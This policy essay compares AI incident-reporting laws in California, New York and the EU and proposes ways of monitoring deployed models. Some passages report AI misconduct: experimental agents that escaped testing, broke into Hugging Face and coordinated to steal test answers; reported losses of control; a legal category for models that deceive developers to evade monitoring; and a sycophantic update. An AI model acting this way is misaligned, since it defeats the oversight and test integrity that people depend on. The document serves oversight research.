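Each of these large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, developers must also review the framework every year, publish any changes within 30 days, and publish a transparency report on each new model. Every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. They can choose another reasonable schedule for these summaries, according to *What SB 53, California's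 new AI law, does*.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done something on a short list, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a chatbot contributed to 100 suicides in 100 different homes, the deaths would not meet this definition. A similar definition for opioids would have excluded almost every overdose, because people usually overdose one at a time.

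Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", and the law recognises four:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

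The developer must tell the emergency services office within 15 days of discovery. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very brief. Under the section of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces, it gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The FDA often could not interpret reports of deaths on fast-acting fentanyl because the reports lacked clinical details, and California's officials could have the same difficulty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, concludes that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the office does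 not depend entirely on developers.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or does not follow its own framework.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. The final text covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. At Purdue, many of the warnings about suspicious doctors came from sales representatives. Employees in similar roles at an AI developer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

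### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The governor signed the law in December 2025 and signed amendments to it the following March. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

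The final version of New York's RAISE Act leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and sets up a state office that can write further rules. That office could later tighten the duties, or soften them if developers persuade it to.

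### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect it from theft. The developer must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

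Under the Act, a single death can be a serious incident. The definition also includes serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It applies whether the AI system led to the harm directly or indirectly. It could therefore cover a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, though someone would still have to show that the conversations led to the death.

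A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Under the Code, a developer has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Code also commits developers to monitor their models after release and give independent evaluators access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

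The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order developers to restrict or recall them. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The federal order and the future of state laws

The executive order of June 2026 created no reporting duty and set no binding requirements for the period after release. It invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release.

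According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), export controls kept two Anthropic models off the market from June 12 to July 1. The controls restricted access and were not a penalty for breaking a monitoring duty. A developer worried about similar controls has a reason to please officials, but the order sets no fixed standard for it to meet.

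Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026, though members of both parties had proposed it. A House draft from June would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In mid-November, a comprehensive bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). Smith expects different state laws to persist after the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

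California already allows its emergency services office to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's. If it does, developers that follow the federal standard would not have to report twice.

The table compares the reporting duties.

| Regime | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast | Who first decides that an event qualifies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
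| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
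| European Union, AI Act and Code | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The developer | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United States, June 2026 order | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |

### Where the duties leave room for evasion

SB 53 requires developers to publish a plan and comply with it honestly, but it doesn't require any particular result. A developer that faithfully follows a weak plan has met its duty, much as a drug company could have met the revised opioid program's goal by educating doctors. The penalty for breaking a plan also gives developers a reason to write vague ones. The attorney general can check whether a developer kept a promise to have outside experts test every model for two weeks, but a promise to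 use outside experts "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break.

The AI Act is stronger here because it requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so a company could follow its plan and still be in breach. But under the Code, each developer sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office would have to show that those criteria were inadequate, and it has little experience to draw on.

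Developers can also rewrite their frameworks without anyone's permission. Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model that fails a certain test. Its new model fails, but a rival has just released a better one, so the developer deletes the promise and releases the model the next day. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, which might embarrass it. The developer also could not lie about which framework it was following. Under the REMS rules, by contrast, the FDA had to approve a manufacturer's plan, though that did not prevent the agency from approving a poor one.

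Developers hold almost all the data under the American laws. California receives summaries of internal risk assessments, but not the full assessments or the records behind them. From 2027, its emergency services office will publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on incidents, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders will therefore see roughly what the FDA saw in the fentanyl consortium's pooled assessments. California's officials will at least know which company sent each report, and they may share the reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The AI Office can go further by testing a model itself.

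New York's deadline is much shorter than California's but could produce a later report because it may start later. If a model causes an injury on June 1, engineers discover what happened on June 5, and a company committee determines on June 30 that it was a critical safety incident, the California report is due on June 20, but New York's might not be due until July 3. A short deadline does little good if the company can decide when it starts. Neither law can make a developer report an incident it never noticed, so poor monitoring can delay a report indefinitely.

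None of these regimes has officials routinely review a developer's marketing alongside its safety evidence. SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't cover an advertisement that presents a chatbot as a good companion for lonely teenagers. General consumer protection law applies to such claims, but other officials usually enforce it after someone complains. The FDA similarly had different staff review REMS assessments and advertising.

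### The Hugging Face attack

The first major test of SB 53 came from models that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when AI agents running on them reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published in Mission Local, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined in, essentially to steal the answers to the test.

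According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI then published an account admitting the incident and acknowledged that it needed better monitoring of internal tests.

At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. His statement is the closest thing to an official ruling on the incident, and it favours OpenAI. Nobody died or was hurt, so the rule on loss of control did not apply. It is less clear whether the rule on models that deceive their developers applied, because that depends on whether the agents used deception and whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI, which examined the California, New York and Illinois definitions, thought the answer "far from clear". Scott Wiener,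 the state senator who wrote SB 53, argues that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's broader 2024 bill.

California would have had a right to hear about the incident, although a report to the state would not have prevented the attack. As it was, the public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September and sued in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed warning signs for weeks, misled the public about its safeguards, and did not follow its internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

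The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In the reply that Barmann quotes, OpenAI's spokesman does not dispute the number but says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Because SB 53 reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported any of the other incidents, or whether any of them qualified for reporting.

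The complaint's most relevant allegation for evasion is that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, OpenAI used its control of the data to keep a regulator from judging the risk. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to.

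The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. This suggests that the state's older laws cover conduct that SB 53 may not. It does not show that OpenAI complied with SB 53, since prosecutors often choose the law under which a case is easiest to prove.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the best-known claim that a developer had breached SB 53. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required extra safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving its developer or acting against the developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

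OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only to models that also had "long-range autonomy", roughly the ability to pursue goals unaided for a long time. It had concluded that this model did not. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

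OpenAI may have intended this reading from the start, but a developer that writes its own rules has an advantage in disputes over what they mean, especially when they are ambiguous. McBarnet found that British firms used gaps in the tax rules in much the same way, although the government had written those rules. OpenAI also used its own test of autonomy, so the attorney general would need internal records to judge whether the company had applied it honestly. The later attack on Hugging Face involved different, experimental models, so it does not show that the Midas Project was right about this model, but it does make safeguards of that kind look more important.

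### Late reports and weaker promises

Before SB 53, developers that published safety reports late or not at all were breaking voluntary promises at most. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. The company said the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was "not a frontier model".

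SB 53 now requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model. A company could still try to delay its report by calling a release experimental, because the law exempts sharing a model with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. That would be hard to defend if millions of people were using the model. A company could also argue that a product is a minor update rather than a new model.

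Some developers have openly weakened their commitments. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead.

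Both changes are examples of a company influencing the terms of its own duty, which SB 53 allows at any time. Neither looks like evasion, because both companies published their changes and gave reasons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many developers are quietly retreating from their commitments, KQED reported. A quiet change would now be more serious in California, where a large developer must publish its reasons for any material change.

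### Lawsuits, subpoenas and a resignation

Most legal action against developers concerns released products and relies on consumer protection law. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Fortune, 2026). The suit has ten counts, names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida's allegations are unproven, but if a court upholds them, the case would resemble Purdue's, in which staff knew of a danger that the company's marketing played down.

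Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

Other states are still gathering evidence. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12 on behalf of 42 states. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states wrote to demand transparency, and Alabama issued its own subpoena in August. A subpoena does not establish that the company did anything wrong.

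The Federal Trade Commission has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy as part of an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The commission had not announced any findings by early December. Its inquiry could still compare what developers told customers with what their own safety staff knew, which the AI laws do not do.

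California has accused Elon Musk's company xAI, as well as OpenAI, of breaking the law. In January 2026 Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter because its chatbot Grok was producing sexual images of real people without their consent. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) says this violated state civil laws. That week, the social network X, which xAI owns, had announced it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By February Bonta was building a permanent AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The images were a widespread harm from a released product, but the state had to rely on laws other than SB 53.

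By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because he knew how the company produced the reports that outsiders rely on. But he did not identify a specific breach, so a regulator would need documents or more detailed testimony to act on his criticism.

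The lack of any finding against a developer is weak evidence that developers have complied. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. The FDA had not found any violations of its opioid programs after seven years, during which Insys executives bribed doctors.

### Incidents that developers disclosed themselves

Developers have also published damaging information when no law required it. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it so eager to please that it praised bad ideas and encouraged some users' doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it admitted that the model's behaviour had seemed slightly off to some expert testers. OpenAI released the update anyway because its measurements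 looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

That disclosure is useful because it explains the company's mistake as well as the model's. OpenAI had relied on users' approval as a proxy, and the faulty behaviour raised that approval. Getting a comparable account of the opioid programs took years of requests and an appeal under the Freedom of Information Act. Still, OpenAI could not have kept the problem secret, because millions of people could see that ChatGPT was behaving oddly. Hugging Face likewise knew about the July attack before OpenAI did.

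Anthropic had more choice in November 2025, when it reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Without the report, the public might never have learned that the hackers had used Anthropic's model. But some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details other organisations would need to check the account or look for the same attackers in their own systems. A company that discloses an incident voluntarily also decides how much to disclose, and regulators have no way to count the incidents that developers choose not to publish.

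## Monitoring and reporting that the developer does not control

The opioid manufacturers supplied most of the evidence the FDA used to judge their safety programs, and AI developers now supply most of the evidence about their own models. A regulator can reduce that dependence by collecting evidence from other people and checking the developer's figures against records that are hard to alter. This would take six measures: harm goals that the developer sets before release, access to usage data, separate reports for each model and product, reporting channels outside the company, protection for employees who report problems, and a joint review of marketing and safety evidence. Working versions of several exist, but no country appears to have combined them for frontier models.

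### Four proposals

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) offers the proposal closest to the FDA's methods. It compares 11 American systems for reporting harm from drugs, vehicles, aircraft, software and other products. Under its plan, developers would have to report certain severe events, such as security breaches, and anyone else could report lesser harms voluntarily. Existing agencies would take the reports where they could, so a failure in a medical device would go to the FDA. The list of events developers must report would start short, because a broad or vague duty can overwhelm an agency with poor reports, and would grow as officials learned what to ask for.

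Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports alone can't show how common a harm is. Stein and colleagues would fill that gap by having governments also collect usage figures. Governments could start with voluntary requests, but the companies on the best terms with officials would then probably supply the most data. Under a 2017 law, Britain's Office for National Statistics can already require businesses to answer its surveys.

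*The Watchtower Imperative* argues that developers test their models as if every user were a healthy adult. It proposes that software imitating children, adolescents and older people continually probe a released model. Specialists, such as child psychologists and experts on ageing, would investigate what the software found, and monitors would then track real use by age group. The evaluator could count a risk as covered only if it had a test, a baseline and a threshold for action.

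Ansari surveys what is technically possible while a model is running. The least developed of the survey's twenty mechanisms are mostly the ones that would best expose a dishonest company, because they let others verify evidence without trusting the company that runs the model. One example is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer.

| Proposal | Main evidence | Who would run it | Main weakness |
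|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reporting | Reports from developers, businesses and users | Government agencies | No rates without usage figures |
| Interconnected monitoring | Usage figures combined with incident reports | Governments, with outside researchers | Companies supply most of the figures |
| Evaluation by age group | Simulated users, expert tests and monitoring of real use | Any evaluator independent of developers | Its measures still need validation |
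| Controls on running models | Technical records of each request | Regulators, treaty bodies, industry groups or cloud companies | The best checks on a dishonest company are not ready |

The proposals are mostly compatible, but they differ on minor harms. Gailmard and colleagues would begin with severe events, whereas *The Watchtower Imperative* recommends that regulators combine many weak signals, because dependence on a chatbot may never produce one dramatic incident. The opioid record gives some support to both, since many of the death reports the FDA received had too little detail to interpret, but most overdoses happened one at a time. A regulator could ask for a full report on each severe event and a simple quarterly count of the lesser ones.

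### Harm goals and comparison groups before release

The program for long-acting opioids had no target for reducing overdoses and began everywhere at once, so nobody could isolate its effect. An AI developer can avoid both problems. Before release, it could file with the regulator a list of the harms it will measure, the current rate of each, and the increase at which it will withdraw the model. It could then give the new model to a random group of users before releasing it to everyone else.

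Suppose a developer gives its new model to a random million users and keeps another random million on the old one. After a month, reviewers find that the new model encouraged self-harm in 300 cases and the old model in 200. That difference is too large to be due to chance. If the developer had promised to withdraw the new model after a 25 percent increase in such cases, it would have to withdraw it. Without that promise, it could argue afterwards that 300 cases in a million users is still very few.

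A staged release helps only if the developer measures the right thing, which OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update to ChatGPT did not.

The baselines also need to distinguish groups of users. *The Watchtower Imperative* suggests tracking how long people take to end a session, how often they come back, and how their time with AI compares with their time with other people. The paper presents its categories as hypotheses, so a regulator should not yet treat a long session as a harm in itself.

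This method would miss some harms. A fraudster with the old model and a fraudster with the new one can target the same victims, so comparing users would not show which model did more damage. Measuring slow harms requires keeping a comparison group on the old model for many months, and those users would have to wait for improvements. A staged release also can't measure a catastrophe that may happen once or never.

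### Turning reports into a rate

Suppose people use a model N times and file R reports of a certain harm. If they report a fraction q of all cases, the true number of cases is R divided by q, and the rate of harm per use is:

h = R / (q × N)

A regulator that has only R can't calculate this. It could get N fairly easily, because the major providers already meter every request to bill for it, as Ansari found. The fraction q is much harder to find, and a developer can influence it.

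Suppose developers A and B each have a model that handles 10 million conversations a month, of which 10,000 are harmful. A puts a report button beside every answer, and people report 20 percent of the harmful conversations, or 2,000. B uses a long form on a separate website that asks for an account number, and people report 2 percent, or 200. Judged by reports, B's model looks ten times safer. Even if it caused three times as much harm as A's, B would receive only 600 reports and its model would still look safer. A regulator that ranked developers by their reports would reward B for its bad form and give A a reason to hide its button.

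Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the record, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases passed each step, only 1 in 64 would reach the database. Dramatic harms to articulate, English-speaking consumers are the most likely to be included.

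*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, compared an index of incidents with an index of usage and found that usage was rising substantially faster. AI may be getting safer per use, but the comparison rests on three annual data points and mixes near misses with actual harm. Recorded incidents per use would also fall if q fell, for instance because journalists stopped treating chatbot errors as news.

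*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for some of this. Its demonstration model estimates the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to distinguish a rise in harm from a rise in attention. These corrections help show whether harm is growing, but they don't show how much harm goes unreported.

A regulator can sometimes draw a conclusion without knowing q exactly. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) shows how to do this for groups of people. Suppose one group of loan applicants reports discrimination 1.75 times as often as the average applicant, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely to report discrimination when they experience it. The group's true rate of discrimination is then at least 1.75 divided by 1.25, or 1.4 times the average.

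Similarly, if a regulator knew that A's users were at most five times as likely as B's to report a harm, ten times as many reports about A would mean that B was at least twice as safe. In the example, A's users are ten times as likely to report, which accounts for the whole gap.

### How an audit estimates unreported harm

An independent auditor can estimate q by reading a random sample of conversations. Suppose the auditor draws 50,000 from each developer, and trained reviewers judge about 50 in each sample to be harmful. That rate of 1 in 1,000 implies about 10,000 harmful conversations among each developer's 10 million. A received 2,000 reports and B received 200, so q is 20 percent for A and 2 percent for B.

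Each sample contains only about 50 harmful conversations, so the estimates of q are imprecise. A's q probably lies between 15 and 27 percent, and B's between 1.5 and 2.7 percent. These ranges are far apart, so the auditor can be confident that B's reporting channel works much worse than A's.

The audit also measures the rate of harm directly, but calculating q is still useful because audits are slow and reports arrive every day. If A received 3,000 reports the next month from the same number of conversations, and had not changed its reporting channel, the regulator could estimate about 15,000 harmful conversations without waiting for another audit. The regulator would still have to repeat the audit regularly, because q changes.

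Reviewers' mistakes matter a great deal when harm is rare. If they wrongly flagged just 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, they would add about 50 false cases to each sample of 50,000, double the apparent harm and halve the estimate of q. A second reviewer should check every flagged conversation. A random sample of that size would usually contain no cases of a harm that occurs once in a million conversations. Auditors could use software to pick out suspicious conversations, read more of those and weight the results, but they would still be unsure about cases the software missed.

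An audit of text also can't find harm that happened after the conversation ended, so a regulator needs another source for that. Hospitals could ask patients they treat for self-harm whether a chatbot was involved, much as they ask about drugs and alcohol. Comparing those cases with the developer's reports would give a separate estimate of q for one of the most serious harms.

### Keeping the audit honest

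The auditor, rather than the developer, has to draw the sample from a complete log. Billing records can help check that the log is complete, because a developer that removed awkward conversations would have to explain why the log's totals no longer matched what customers paid for. A regulator could also hold some harmful conversations with the model, unannounced, and check whether they appeared in the log and whether the reviewers caught them.

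Developers also have to keep their logs long enough for the auditor to examine them. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs on its developer platform for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to retain none of their data. Google's standard period is 90 days. The FDA took more than a year to complete some of its reviews, and if an auditor took that long, the logs would be gone. The law could require developers to seal a small random sample of logs each month and keep it until the auditor has finished with it.

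Many audits have not been very independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI assessments in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. They list possible remedies, including pooled or public funding, a regulator's list of auditors with rotating assignments, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Even with these remedies, an audit can become a ritual that produces documents but no assurance, as *The Watchtower Imperative* warns. Unannounced tests of the auditors would make this failure harder to hide.

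### Privacy and trade secrets

The most serious objection to this design is that it involves reading private conversations. Stein and Dunlop (2024) warn in *Safe beyond sale* that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. They mention the option of monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would protect consumers' privacy but miss harms such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot.

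Much of the design needs only counts, which don't require anyone to read conversations. The audit does need the text of conversations, but in the example it uses only 1 in 200. The auditor could work inside the developer's systems on text without names, export only totals, and be legally barred from passing anything to the police except in an emergency. These limits would reduce the risk but not remove it, since a long conversation can identify a person who never gives a name.

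Researchers have built collections of chats donated by consenting users, but people with the most embarrassing or dangerous conversations may be the least likely to donate them. Software can also replace some of the human reading. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes Clio, a system Anthropic uses to group conversations, with its model Claude labeling each group. Clio shows that large-scale analysis is practical, but Anthropic runs it, so a regulator would need an independent version or a way to test the results.

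Trade secrets are easier to deal with. Stein and colleagues note that figures on each industry's use of a model could show rivals where to find customers. But they also warn that commercial interests have conflicted with public safety where governments have promised companies full confidentiality. Researchers waited almost six years for the FDA's records on the long-acting opioid program. A law could set a publication date, such as one year after the regulator receives the figures. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, so the figures would be worth little to a rival but still useful to researchers.

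### Models with no central log

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody knows N and auditors have no log to sample, so the formula can't give a rate. Cloud companies that host open models do have usage records, so a regulator could require them to report usage. Surveys can give a rough idea of the rest, as the US Census Bureau's survey of AI use does for businesses.

Hospitals, security teams and victims can still report harm, and a cluster of similar cases may be enough for a warning even when the rate of harm is unknown. But regulators should not treat a low count as evidence that an open model is safe, because people who run the model privately have no obvious company to complain to.

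### Separate figures for each model and product

The fentanyl manufacturers pooled their results for nearly five years. An AI developer can do the same across its own products. Suppose its general assistant has 98 million conversations a month, with one harm per 100,000, and its companion app for lonely people has 2 million, with one harm per 1,000. The pooled rate sounds low, at about 3 per 100,000, but the companion app causes two-thirds of the harm with 2 percent of the conversations.

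Most existing forms would not allow such a breakdown. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Developers told them that fixing a flaw also requires knowing the model's version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through its website, a direct connection or another company's product.

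A report should also name the cloud company that hosts the model, because hosts add their own safeguards. Ansari gives the example of Google, which runs its own check for child abuse images on pictures that customers send to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The same model may therefore be safer on one service than on another.

Users often won't know which version they were using. If the report names the product and the time, the developer can look up the rest, and the regulator can check a sample of the developer's answers. One extra report can double a small product's apparent rate, so regulators could combine several months of reports for each small product separately.

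### Channels outside the company

Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers often did not know where to report a flaw. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. They also found little sign that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same trick might work on several models.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting flaws in AI systems, with a public demonstration version. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and some recipients have committed to accept its reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, which should make them more willing to use it. But nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports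 or faster fixes.

FLARE-AI does not keep the reports, which protects the people who file them but also means that nobody automatically has the total, R. Monitoring would require a public body to have at least a basic record of every report, even if the details went elsewhere.

Ordinary users also need a way to report problems. Users' complaints on social media alerted OpenAI to the fault in its April 2025 update, but Dai and colleagues point out that this works only for problems that make popular posts. They propose collecting individual reports about one system and acting when a pattern appears. A developer, a business customer or an outside body could collect the reports. In one of their examples, a hospital system gathers staff reports about software that writes up medical appointments. If the reports showed, say, that the software often made errors with medicines that patients take on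 a schedule, the hospital could warn its clinicians and tell the software company. They know of no reporting system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

Some victims, such as children, rarely report harm themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, and every account came from someone else, such as a journalist, a litigant or a company. According to the paper, its sources are also likely to undercount harms that build up slowly. Schools and family doctors could report some of these harms if the form let them describe a worrying pattern as well as a single event.

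A form that is easy to use will attract trivial complaints, but software can group similar reports so that officials read one summary instead of a thousand complaints. If officials look for patterns, a single complaint need not trigger an investigation. Severity should still count, and *The Watchtower Imperative* proposes escalating one grave case ahead of many minor ones. A rival or a campaign group might flood the system on purpose, so officials would need to check a sample of reports against the developer's logs.

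A report that explains how someone got a model to describe a weapon also shows others how to do it, and a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. The public body could hold the date, the product and the type of harm, while the full method went only to the developer and a security agency until they had fixed the flaw. Possessing child abuse images can be a crime, even as evidence. FLARE-AI asks about such images at the start and directs people to the proper authorities, but only one of the 12 existing systems gives similar guidance.

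Longpre and colleagues also accept that small developers will find it harder to connect their systems to an automated reporting system. A free public form would save them from building their own. Gailmard and colleagues suggest matching duties to a company's size and technical skill. The number of users would be a fairer measure of size than revenue alone, because a small company with a popular companion app can harm many people.

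### Protection for employees

California's SB 53 leaves out most AI staff in sales and customer support, although many of the warnings at Purdue came from sales representatives. A stronger rule would cover everyone who works for the developer, including contractors. It would let them report to the regulator without telling a manager first, regardless of any confidentiality agreement. If the developer dismissed someone soon after a report, it would have to show that it had another reason. Employees can reveal things that logs don't record, such as a decision to make the complaint form longer so that fewer people finish it.

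In aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other workers, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, can suspend their licences. People who report their own mistakes receive protection from civil liability and from penalties such as suspension. Gailmard and colleagues credit the system with significantly improving aviation's safety culture. Ansari recommends a similar separation between the people who investigate AI incidents and those who regulate the companies.

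Protecting a company is riskier than protecting an employee. Gailmard and colleagues suggest sparing developers punishment if they report an incident promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. That exception is essential. Purdue stopped visiting some of the doctors it suspected, and a looser rule might have let it report a few of them and claim protection for the rest. The protection should cover only the incident the company reports, and should end if the company's files show that it knew about the incident much earlier.

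Employees can also be mistaken, or angry about something else. A regulator should treat their reports as a reason to ask for documents, not as proof. Anonymity may also fail, because sometimes only three or four people know about a hidden fault. For them, the rules on dismissal matter more than a confidential form.

### Marketing claims and safety data together

Reviewing marketing and safety evidence together, which the FDA did not routinely do for opioids, could catch false claims about AI. Gailmard and colleagues give the example of companies that sold legal research tools as "hallucination-free". Researchers found that the tools invented facts or sources at high rates.

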